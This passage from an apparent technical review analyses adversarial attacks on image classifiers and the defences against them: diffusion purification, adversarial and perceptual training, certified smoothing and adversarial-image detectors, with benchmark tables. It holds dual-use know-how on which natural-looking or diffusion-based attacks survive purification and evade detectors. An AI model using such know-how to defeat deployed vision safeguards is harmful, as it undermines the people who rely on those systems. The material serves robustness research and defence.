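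A noise attack can also transfer as well as InSUR. DeCoWA, which calculates the gradient on warped copies of the image, raised the noise attack's success on broad categories from 22.8% to 63.7%, compared with 57.4% for InSUR with DeCoWA. The noise attack used ten warped copies and InSUR two, so the comparison isn't quite even. The noise was also much more visible, with an LPIPS distance of 0.207 compared with 0.048. When Hu and colleagues allowed InSUR larger changes, it again had the higher success rate, at an LPIPS distance of only 0.086.

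### How diffusion purification works

Compression removes noise by accident. Purification tries to remove it deliberately, by rebuilding the image before the classifier receives it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses an ordinary diffusion model and leaves the classifier as it is. It works in three steps:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the attacked image.
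2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, with some fresh randomness at each step.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The first step uses the formula from diffusion training, which multiplies the image by √α and the random noise by √(1 − α). A setting t\*, between 0 and 1, determines how far the process goes. As t\* rises, α falls, so the image becomes fainter and the noise stronger.

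Suppose α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models. A perturbation of 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes about 0.063 on this scale, and the first step shrinks it to 0.060. The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.316, more than five times as large. Suppose instead that an editor has changed the colour of a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 0.2. The first step shrinks this change to 0.19, but the random noise in the patch's average colour is about 0.316/20, or 0.016. The new colour is still obvious, so the diffusion model will probably rebuild the patch in that colour.

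Anyone who knew the exact adversarial perturbation could still detect it under the added noise, though. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the shrunken perturbation has an L2 length of about 3.3, ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The diffusion model has learned what photographs look like, so it tends to remove a faint irregular pattern along with the noise. It should keep a plausible edit, because the edited picture already looks like a photograph.

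Nie and colleagues support their method with two theorems. Let p_t and q_t be the distributions of clean and attacked images after noise has been added up to time t. The first theorem shows that the difference between them never grows:

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)}{\partial t}\le 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (D_KL) measures how much two distributions differ. It applies to recoloured or foggy images as well as to pixel noise, so it doesn't explain why DiffPure removes some changes and keeps others.

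The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x, with high probability:

$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\le\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

Here ε_a is the adversarial perturbation, γ grows with t\*, and C_δ and C_s are constants. The bound is lowest at t\* = 0, when no purification takes place, so it describes the damage purification may do, not its benefit.

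In practice, accuracy under attack first rises with t\* and then falls as the process erases the object. When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the second step, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

### What purification leaves behind

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against attackers who could calculate gradients through the whole defence. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.2% on clean images, 70.0% under L-infinity noise of 8/255 and 55.0% under stAdv, the attack that moves pixels. The strengths of the two attacks are not directly comparable. Purification may handle coherent changes less well, which would fit the lower score for stAdv, but Nie and colleagues suggest that stAdv changed the images more. They also say that DiffPure can't defend against colour changes.

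A coarse pattern does not guarantee that an attack survives image processing. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) attacked three ImageNet networks by changing pixels, the magnitudes or phases of wave patterns, or a combination of these. The perturbations were mostly high-frequency for ResNet-50 and mostly middle- and low-frequency for the two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. The table shows accuracy before and after purification for the pixel attack.

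| Network | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 70.1% | 1.2% | 64.3% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 76.0% | 0.2% | 74.5% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 78.8% | 0.1% | 77.3% |

Purification restored accuracy on the transformers almost to the level of purified clean images, even though the perturbations used against them were coarser. The attack penalised large perturbations, so these patterns were still faint. A change probably survives purification only if it is strong enough to remain clear in the added noise and plausible enough for the diffusion model to rebuild. The attacks targeted only the classifiers, so the results don't show how well purification would resist an attacker who prepares for it.

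The table also shows that purification reduced accuracy on clean images by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* that the process often damages normal content because it works without information about which parts of the pixels are adversarial.

### JPEG and DiffPure on generated images

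Hu and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 75 and the purification method DiffPure to the attacks in their comparison. DiffPure noticeably weakened the noise attack, more than JPEG did. But AdvDiff and SD-NAE had higher success rates after purification than before. Hu and colleagues attribute the durability of these two attacks to their use of a diffusion model to generate images.

This explanation fits SD-NAE. SD-NAE changes only the representation of the prompt, and the diffusion model then draws the whole image in the normal way, so DiffPure should leave the result mostly intact. But SD-NAE also made by far the largest changes to the picture. Some of these may have changed the correct label, and purification would preserve the new object too. AdvDiff's success rate was only 4.9% before any defence, so it could not fall much further.

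Purification should not make an attack stronger. The most likely explanation for the rise in success rates is that DiffPure caused some errors itself, as it did on Amerehi and Healy's clean images. The right baseline for measuring this would be unattacked versions of the same images that had also passed through DiffPure.

Both defences usually weakened InSUR, but only to a limited extent. With JPEG, it was the only method that consistently succeeded more than 80% of the time on the surrogate. Some of its changes are visible and ordinary, such as fog around a castle or different lighting on a jellyfish. That weakening suggests that finer detail also contributes, which fits Collins and colleagues' explanation that a realistic generated picture can carry hidden noise.

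### Noise shaped to fit the photograph

Yoshida and Okuda's attack, IFAP, is meant to make additive noise as durable as image content. Ordinary noise attacks limit the size of the noise, but IFAP also matches the noise's strength at each frequency to the photograph's. A smooth sky would receive little fine noise, while a rough fabric could receive more. This should help the noise survive JPEG compression, which must keep a photograph's strong patterns for the picture to stay recognisable.

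Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes tests of IFAP on house numbers, general objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. The perturbed images were closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of earlier attacks, and they fooled a range of networks. They also withstood JPEG compression and blurring better than the earlier ones. The university gives no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

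The Freq_Cossim measure compares the frequency profile of the noise with that of the photograph. IFAP forces the two to match, so it is almost certain to score high. A high score also doesn't show that the noise resembles a real object, because that depends on the phases too. DiffPure would be a harder test than JPEG, because a diffusion model has learned how the parts of a photograph fit together as well as how strong each frequency usually is.

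### Printed and three-dimensional objects

A printed attack has to survive many changes at once. The printer and the lighting both alter its colours, and the camera photographs it at an angle and compresses the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version of these combined changes, which defeated plain PGD completely. Large visible features should survive better, although Casper and colleagues' printed patches gave widely varying results.

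Hu and colleagues also generated three-dimensional objects in simulation. They kept each object's coarse shape, altered its finer features, and optimised the attack over random camera positions. They then made a compressed video of each object rotating and counted ResNet-50's most frequent label across the frames as its classification of the video. ResNet-50 classified only 21.5% of the unattacked videos correctly. The attack made it misclassify 92.2% of those, or about one in five of all the videos.

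Hu and colleagues re-rendered attacked objects in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with different lighting, materials and camera settings to test whether the effect depended on the original rendering. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 20.0%, so the attack weakened. Under the new conditions, its accuracy was 59.1% on objects made without InSUR's estimate of the finished image. The 39-point gap suggests that much of the full attack's effect survived the new rendering, at least on the model used to build the attack.

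## Does protection against pixel noise also protect against natural changes?

Purification cleans an image and leaves the classifier alone. Adversarial training, the standard defence against pixel noise, changes the classifier instead. Let θ be the classifier's parameters, L the loss, and S(x) the set of altered versions of image x that the defender wants the classifier to withstand. Adversarial training then looks for

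$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker looks for the version of the image that causes the highest loss (the maximum), and the defender chooses parameters θ that keep this loss low on average (the minimum). In practice, a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) produce a high-loss version of each training image, and the training algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the loss on it.

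The training formula covers only images in S(x). If S(x) holds every image within 8/255 of the original, training does not directly teach the network to correctly classify recoloured or foggy versions outside that set. Even within the set, PGD may miss the image with the highest loss, so success in training is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

Some protection may still extend to changes outside the set, depending on the model. Suppose a classifier scores a row of four pixels with the weights (3, −1, 3, −1), and the correct class leads by 0.25. Noise of up to 0.03 per pixel can lower the score by at most 0.03 × 8 = 0.24, so the label cannot change. Darkening the whole row by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and changes the label. A classifier with the weights (2, −2, 2, −2) and the same lead is equally robust to the noise, but darkening the row does not affect its score because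 the contributions cancel out.

According to the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), making a model more robust to the worst L2 perturbation provably makes it more robust to random noise. No such theorem covers snow or colour changes, so researchers have to test robustness to these separately.

### ImageNet-UA

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced a benchmark of attacks that defenders must not use in training. For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divided it by the sum of the best accuracies they could get by training directly against that attack. They averaged the results over six attacks, including fog, snow and warping. A score of 100 would mean the network did as well as defences built for each attack. The table gives scores for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

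| L-infinity limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity noise | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on very faint noise more than doubled the score against unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. Training on noise stronger than 8/255 made the networks worse against unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that these networks had fitted L-infinity noise too closely. A general loss of accuracy explains only part of the decline, since clean accuracy fell by about 16% of its value between 4/255 and 32/255, while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by about 25%.

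The paper's later version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expands the benchmark to 19 attacks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each attack has a distortion function A with settings δ, and uses PGD to find the most harmful settings:

$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

The norm here limits the settings of the distortion, while the pixels may change by much more. Eight attacks determine the main score, which is a network's average accuracy against them:

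- Elastic warps the image, much as stAdv does.
- Snow adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes.
- JPEG changes the numbers that encode the compressed image.
- Pixel makes parts of the image look low-resolution.
- Wood adds a pattern of rings, and Gabor a striped texture.
- Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars.
- Kaleidoscope covers the image with coloured polygons.

Few of the ImageNet-UA attacks would pass as part of an ordinary photograph. ImageNet-UA mainly tests whether a defence works against unfamiliar changes, and only Snow and Elastic come close to the natural-looking attacks in other studies. The correct labels mostly still apply after the attacks. Human raters chose the right class for 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, although the figure for Glitch was only 80.2%.

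### Where noise training helps and where it fails

The next table gives accuracy under some of these attacks. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are large networks that had no adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | Noise, 4/255 | Snow | Elastic | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
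| ResNet-50, L2 limit of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ViT-B/16, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.2% | 42.6% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

Noise training gave ResNet-50 some protection against snow and warping. It did almost nothing against Kaleidoscope, and L-infinity training raised accuracy under Gabor only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but on ResNet-50 its advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, average accuracy is 10.4% with L-infinity training and 10.2% with L2.

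The choice of network matters at least as much. With the same training limit of 4/255, ResNet-50 averaged 7.9% and the vision transformer 25.8%. Adversarial training on pixel noise also helps newer designs. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters averaged 9.7%, while an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base of about the same size averaged 22.3%. The adversarially trained model was less accurate on clean images, at 76.1% compared with 83.8%.

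DINOv2's high average may overstate its robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with stronger attacks from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences, DINOv2's accuracy under pixel noise fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, so PGD had missed some of the model's errors. The benchmark's eight attacks also rely on PGD and may miss errors too.

How developers select the training data may also matter. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes black-box tests of models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests used masks, artistic versions of images and natural-looking corruptions. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected collections were more robust than models trained on far more data.

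Noise training compares worst with standard training when there is no attacker. When the settings of the same distortions were chosen at random, the standard ResNet-50 was 55.2% accurate and the L-infinity-trained one 40.6%. The gap comes mostly from the L-infinity-trained network's lower accuracy on clean images, since each network kept about three-quarters of its clean accuracy. Still, someone who expects ordinary bad weather and no attacker would be better off with the standard network.

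Adversarially trained models can also help attackers, who can use them as surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on such models transfer better than those made on standard models, most of all to other adversarially trained models. The paper attributes this to meaningful features the models share. Publishing a robust model may therefore make other people's models easier to attack.

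### The strength of the tested defence

Papers on natural-looking attacks often report success against "adversarially trained" models. Many of these are Inception and ResNet-type networks from around 2018, trained on single-step gradient noise that was partly generated using other networks. This training gives little protection against an attacker who can run PGD on the model itself. By comparison, the four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues used were 71.0% to 79.7% accurate on clean images and 42.2% to 62.3% accurate under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255.

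*RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) makes the same criticism of black-box attacks in general. On ImageNet, the most advanced attacks had limited success even against simple adversarially trained models. Models that withstood strong white-box attacks were also more robust to black-box attacks. An attack's success depended heavily on whether the surrogate and target models were similarly robust.

Natural-looking attacks therefore do not always bypass adversarial training. Against the stronger ResNet-50 that Fazlija and colleagues used, the six attacks succeeded on between 8% and 92% of images. A new attack's success rate against a 2018 network is a poor guide to where it would fall in that range.

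### Training against perceptual distance

A defender can replace the set S(x) with a wider one. Tong and colleagues did this by allowing more noise in the background than in the foreground. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to include every change that people would not notice, using the LPIPS distance as a substitute for human judgement. To calculate it, they pass an image through a network, scale the activations at each position to length one, divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions, and join everything into one long list φ(x). Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) then uses

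$$S(x)=\{x' : \lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

Finding the worst image in this set is harder than with pixel noise, because there is no simple way to project an image back into the set. During training, the attack therefore maximises the classification loss minus a penalty that applies when the distance exceeds ε. The resulting image may slightly exceed this limit, which matters little for training but would be unacceptable in a test. The distance can be measured by a separate network, such as AlexNet, or by the classifier itself. If the classifier is used, the distance measure changes during training.

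L2 distance would work badly here because a limit large enough to allow a slight recolouring would also allow so much noise that the network could learn very little.

The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. "All five" is the share of images that the network classified correctly under all five attacks: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, JPEG, warping and recolouring.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity noise | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Strongest perceptual attack |
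|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

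PAT used none of the five attacks in training, yet its accuracy under all five was more than double that of the best alternative. It lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 17 points. As the last column shows, Laidlaw and colleagues found errors for nearly every image when they searched the perceptual set thoroughly, so PAT is still far from solving the problem it was designed to solve.

Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit on their own attacks. On the same 100 classes, PAT averaged 26.2%. The best noise-trained network averaged 25.0% in the paper's detailed results but 22.6% in its main text, so PAT led by either 1.2 or 3.6 points. Polygons and wood rings are easy to see, so many of these images probably fall outside the set that PAT covers.

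The same limit applies to many natural-looking attacks, whose changes are plausible but easy to see, such as a repainted wall.

### Training on combined edits

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combined L-infinity noise with visible changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Their attack applies these edits one after another, using gradient steps to adjust a setting for each, such as the rotation angle, within a fixed range.

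The order of the edits changes the result. Brightening a pixel of 0.4 by 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.5 to raise the contrast gives 0.9, while the reverse order gives 0.8. The attack therefore also searches for the most harmful order. It uses gradients, starting from a weighted mixture of all the edits at each position in the sequence, increasing the weights of those that raise the loss, and finally assigning each edit to one position. This search raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with random orders.

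Networks trained on these combined edits were on average 30 to 60 percentage points more accurate under the visible edits than other adversarially trained networks. When the attack used all six components, the gain was 15 to 22 points. These are large improvements, but the tests used the same kinds of edit as the training. They show that a defender can protect a network against a list of known edits, but they did not measure protection against other changes, such as fog or a new background.

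### Training on generated images

A generative model can produce changes that have no simple formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a generative model to reproduce a natural variation, such as a change in conditions between two sets of photographs. S(x) is then the set of images G(x, δ) that the generator can produce from image x with different settings δ, and the defender trains the classifier on the worst ones. The reported gains over leading adversarially robust classifiers reach 20 to 30 percentage points on tasks with difficult natural conditions. Defenders can also combine several generators, or reuse one on a new dataset without retraining it. However, the comparison favours the method because the rival classifiers were trained to resist noise, not the conditions in the test.

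Generated images can also serve as extra training data when the attack used in training is ordinary noise. The table shows results from Kaufmann and colleagues for one network design on CIFAR-10. PixMix mixes training images with complex pictures such as fractals, and the Meta Noise Generator learns to produce noise that meets several norm limits.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average under unforeseen attacks |
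|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| L-infinity noise, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| The same noise with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| The same noise on 50 million generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| Meta Noise Generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |

The network trained with the generated images was more accurate on both clean and attacked images than the one trained on the original data. The training algorithms may also have differed, so the data may not explain the whole gain. Even so, the result suggests that part of the usual drop in clean accuracy comes from having too few training images. The drops on ImageNet were much larger, and CIFAR-10 is an easier test because it has small images and only ten classes.

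### A certificate for brightness

All these results come from attacks, and a stronger attack may find errors that an earlier one missed. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a given kind can change the label. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, produced certificates for transformations with few settings. If φ(x, α) is the image after a transformation with setting α, the aim is to find a range of settings for which

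$$h(x)=h\big(\phi(x,\alpha)\big)\quad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ in the range}$$

where h is the classifier. Random brightness changes of up to 40% were enough to reduce one leading ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

The method replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier changes an image's brightness by many random amounts, runs the original classifier on each altered image and returns the most common label. Suppose the random amounts follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.2, and the original classifier labels 90% of the altered images "dog".

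Now an attacker brightens the image by b before submitting it. The random changes are then spread around b instead of zero. The defender doesn't know which amounts cause the 10% of wrong answers, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement, in which all of them lie at the bright end of the curve. Even then, the share of "dog" answers is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-|b|/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. For b = 0.1, this is about 78%. It stays above one half until b reaches 1.28 × 0.2, or about 0.256. No brightness change smaller than that, in either direction, can alter the smoothed classifier's label. In practice, the defender estimates the 90% from a large random sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

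Ordinary smoothing instead adds independent noise to every pixel value. With the same σ and the same 90%, it guarantees the label against any perturbation with an L2 length below 0.256. But brightening a 224 by 224 image by 0.256 produces a change with an L2 length of about 99. The brightness certificate can cover a change nearly 400 times as long because it applies to only one direction.

This argument depends on how brightness changes combine. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.05 is the same as brightening by 0.15, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. Two rotations are not exactly equivalent to one larger rotation, because rotating an image involves estimating new pixel values from their neighbours, which blurs the picture slightly. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many sample angles and calculate how much it could differ from the nearest sample at any angle in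 between. If the label at each sample angle is safe against a pixel change of that size, it is safe at every angle.

On ImageNet, one method certified correct labels for 30.4% of images against any rotation of up to 30 degrees. Some of the other images may also be safe, even though the method could not prove it.

### Why no certificate covers every plausible edit

A certificate requires an exact description of what the attacker may do. A brightness change can be described by one number within a set range, but "any plausible edit" can't. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* points out that natural changes in general lack the precise definition that norm-bounded attacks have. When the available distance measures don't match the changes that occur, the worst case can't be evaluated.

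Using an image generator as the transformation would define the natural changes to certify against, but the certificate would be hard to compute. If a rotation certificate needed 6,000 sample angles, two such settings would need 36 million combinations, and the BigGAN model that Reznik and colleagues used has a code of 128 numbers. Smoothing avoids such a grid when two transformations in a row equal one with the combined settings, as with brightness changes, but a generator's edits don't usually combine this way. The certificate would also cover only pictures that this particular generator can produce.

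Even a perfect calculation would not determine which pictures should keep their label. Generators sometimes turn one object into another, and a classifier guaranteed never to change its answer would then be certain to make a mistake. To list all the edits of a photograph that still show a dog, a defender would need a rule for deciding whether any given picture shows a dog, and that rule would already be a perfect dog classifier.

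## Can software detect natural-looking adversarial images?

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to flag adversarial images before anyone acts on the classifier's output. It scores each image and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, so many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

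A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many adversarial images. If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a detection rate of about 95% at a 5% false-alarm rate and 83% at a 1% false-alarm rate. For an AUROC of 0.92, the detection rates are only about 63% and 37%.

False alarms matter because attacks are usually rare. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 images, ten of them adversarial. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms, so even if it caught all ten attacks, about five in six of its alarms would be false.

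### Five signals

*High-frequency energy*, a measure of fine detail in an image, is the simplest signal. Noise attacks usually add fine detail, whereas fog, new colours and smooth warps add little. Simulated rain or a new texture does add fine detail, but a detector that responds to that detail will also respond to real rain.

*Odd internal activations* are patterns of neuron responses that ordinary images rarely produce. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes NIC, a detector that monitors the activations in each layer and how they lead to those in the next. If an attack adds real features of the target class, such as a cat's ears, the activations may look ordinary. Another detector, UnMask, looks for recognisable parts of objects. If the classifier labels an image "bird" but UnMask finds the parts of a bicycle, UnMask flags the image. This check should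 still work when an attack adds fog or changes the background, unless the change also causes errors in the network that finds the parts.

Checking whether a small transformation of the image changes the classifier's prediction can reveal fragile noise. Feature squeezing does this by reducing the number of colours or smoothing the image. With 32 levels per colour channel, the levels are about 8 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change of 2 alters the rounded value only about a quarter of the time, while a change of 100 always does. A strong recolouring therefore survives squeezing, and the classifier will probably give the same wrong answer before and after.

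Other detectors add random noise, but researchers disagree about whether adversarial or clean images should react more strongly to it. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to react more because they lie near the boundary between classes. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, argue that this holds for simple images such as handwritten digits, but that clean images react more when the images are complex photographs. The result evidently depends on the data and the noise, so it is hard to predict for a natural-looking attack.

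*Distance from the training distribution* is often measured by reconstruction. A model trained on clean images rebuilds the input, and a large error suggests an attack. *DiffDefense* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.99 to 1 for PGD and four other attacks using a diffusion model. A plausible edit should be easier to rebuild than noise, and so harder to detect. An unusual edit, such as a purple frog, may still be flagged, but so might an unaltered photograph of an unusual scene.

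*Traces of image generation* are the exception, because natural-looking attacks may strengthen them. A diffusion model can leave faint patterns throughout an image, whether or not the image is adversarial.

### A detector based on gradient energy

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, reduces the high-frequency signal to one number. The detector converts the image to grey and calculates

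$$T(x)=\frac{(Gu)^{\top}P\,(Gu)}{\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}^{2}}$$

Here u is the image with a border of repeated pixels, written as one long list. G turns it into differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and P holds the weights for adding up their squares. The numerator measures how sharply brightness changes across the image. The denominator makes T the same for bright and dim copies of the same image. A defender sets the threshold using clean images, for example so that 5% of them exceed it. The defender needs neither the classifier nor any examples of attacks.

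Corbino assumes that clean images have most of their gradient energy at the edges of objects, while adversarial noise spreads it evenly over the image at the highest possible frequency. In the simplest version of the detector, randomly brightening or darkening each pixel of a uniform grey image of brightness 0.5 by 16/255 raises T from 0 to about 0.06. A smooth pattern with the same maximum change but only two waves across the image in each direction has about 1/2,600 as much gradient energy as the random noise.

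The test used one photograph of peppers and SqueezeNet, a small image network. With a limit of 16/255, the fast gradient sign method raised T to 4.1–5.0 times its original value, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. The smooth pattern, used as a control, changed T by only about 1%. The detector therefore responds to how fine a change is as well as to its size.

One photograph isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. T varies between clean photographs, and gravel or foliage may have much more fine detail than peppers. The noise was also twice the common limit of 8/255. Since gradient energy grows with the square of the size of the noise, PGD noise at 8/255 would probably raise T by only about 25–30%, which could easily fall within the normal variation between clean photographs.

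Natural-looking changes may not fit the assumption. Fog that lets 60% of the light through multiplies every brightness difference by 0.6, which cuts the numerator to 36%. It also usually raises the denominator, so the foggy picture scores lower than the original. Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shift changes the strength of existing edges but creates no detail inside uniform areas. The warping attack of Xiao and colleagues mostly moves existing edges. A pasted photograph of an ordinary object has ordinary gradient energy, except at its outline.

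### Perturbations that follow edges

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the image-and-caption model CLIP as a detector, because even faint noise shifts CLIP's embeddings. The detector measures how similar an image's embedding is to those of ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It rescales the ten similarities using 200 clean images and combines them into one score, with weights taken from the main direction in which the clean images vary.

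The table gives the AUROC for attacks on four classifiers. DeepFool, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a perturbation with a small L2 length.

| Attacked classifier | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.997 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.980 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.982 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.954 | 0.628 | 0.635 |

To explain the difference, Krakover and colleagues applied an edge filter to 200 images and their perturbations. The edges in the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations matched the edges in the photographs more closely than those from the other five attacks did. This is direct evidence that an attack is harder to detect when its perturbation follows the structure of the image. But both attacks make only small pixel changes and don't add objects or weather to the scene.

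The comparison also doesn't account for the size of the perturbations. PGD had a budget of 8/255, while the other two attacks searched for the smallest change that would work. A detector that estimates an image's noise level scored 0.87–0.97 on PGD but only 0.50–0.51 on Carlini–Wagner, which is what we would expect if those perturbations were very faint. Krakover and colleagues found that larger perturbations shift CLIP's embeddings further, so faintness could explain part of the result. A fairer test would scale all the perturbations to the same length, or turn them upside down so that they no longer match the edges in the image.

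Another weakness is that detection depends on how the captions are worded. "An image with noise" helped separate clean from attacked images, but "A noisy image" was almost useless. Krakover and colleagues chose the captions by hand based on how well they worked, and different attacks may need different ones.

### The same detectors on PGD and diffusion attacks

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested several detectors against noise attacks and attacks that use generative models, with photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Diff-PGD, like DiffAttack, uses a diffusion model to keep its images realistic. The table shows the detectors' AUROC.

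| Detector | PGD, 4/255 | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSAD | 0.999 | 0.470 | 0.151 |
| SPAD | 0.985 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.991 | 0.922 | 0.922 |

All three detectors did worse on the diffusion attacks. Wang and colleagues don't report detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, but if the scores for clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, Perturbation Forgery would catch about 96% of PGD images and about 64% of diffusion images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

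EPSAD scored 0.151, far below what guessing would score, so it usually rated Diff-PGD images as less suspicious than clean photographs. EPSAD uses a diffusion model, which may rate images that have passed through another diffusion model as especially typical. A defender could also flag images with unusually low suspicion ratings, but this would add false alarms.

Wang and colleagues designed a detector called Perturbation Forgery. They first collect noise from the fast gradient sign method, then vary its average and spread to imitate other attacks. They add this artificial noise to half of the training images and train a network to tell the two halves apart. Generative attacks tend to change detailed and salient areas more than smooth backgrounds, so the researchers keep the noise only at edges within the regions that a saliency model or Grad-CAM highlights.

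Training the detector without the restriction to edges lowered its AUROC from 0.922 to 0.523 for DiffAttack and 0.555 for Diff-PGD. This is better evidence about structure than the CLIP result, because only the detector's training changed. A detector trained on noise across the whole image can miss a detectable perturbation that follows edges.

Wang and colleagues also tested adversarial make-up, stickers, glasses and masks on faces. Perturbation Forgery scored 0.976 for one make-up attack, 0.922 for another and 0.9999 for each of the physical attacks. The physical attacks may have scored so high partly because the method detected the sticker or mask itself. Faces with harmless stickers, glasses and masks would be a useful control.

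The tests did not include colour shifts or warps. These would probably be harder to detect with software trained on local noise, because they add no separate noise pattern. A change that software misses can still be obvious to people, as DiffAttack's changes were to the viewers surveyed by Fazlija and colleagues.

### Looking for a generator's traces

The autoencoder that compresses and decodes images for Stable Diffusion and similar models usually reproduces its own model's images more accurately than photographs. AEROBLADE, a detector of generated images, uses this difference directly:

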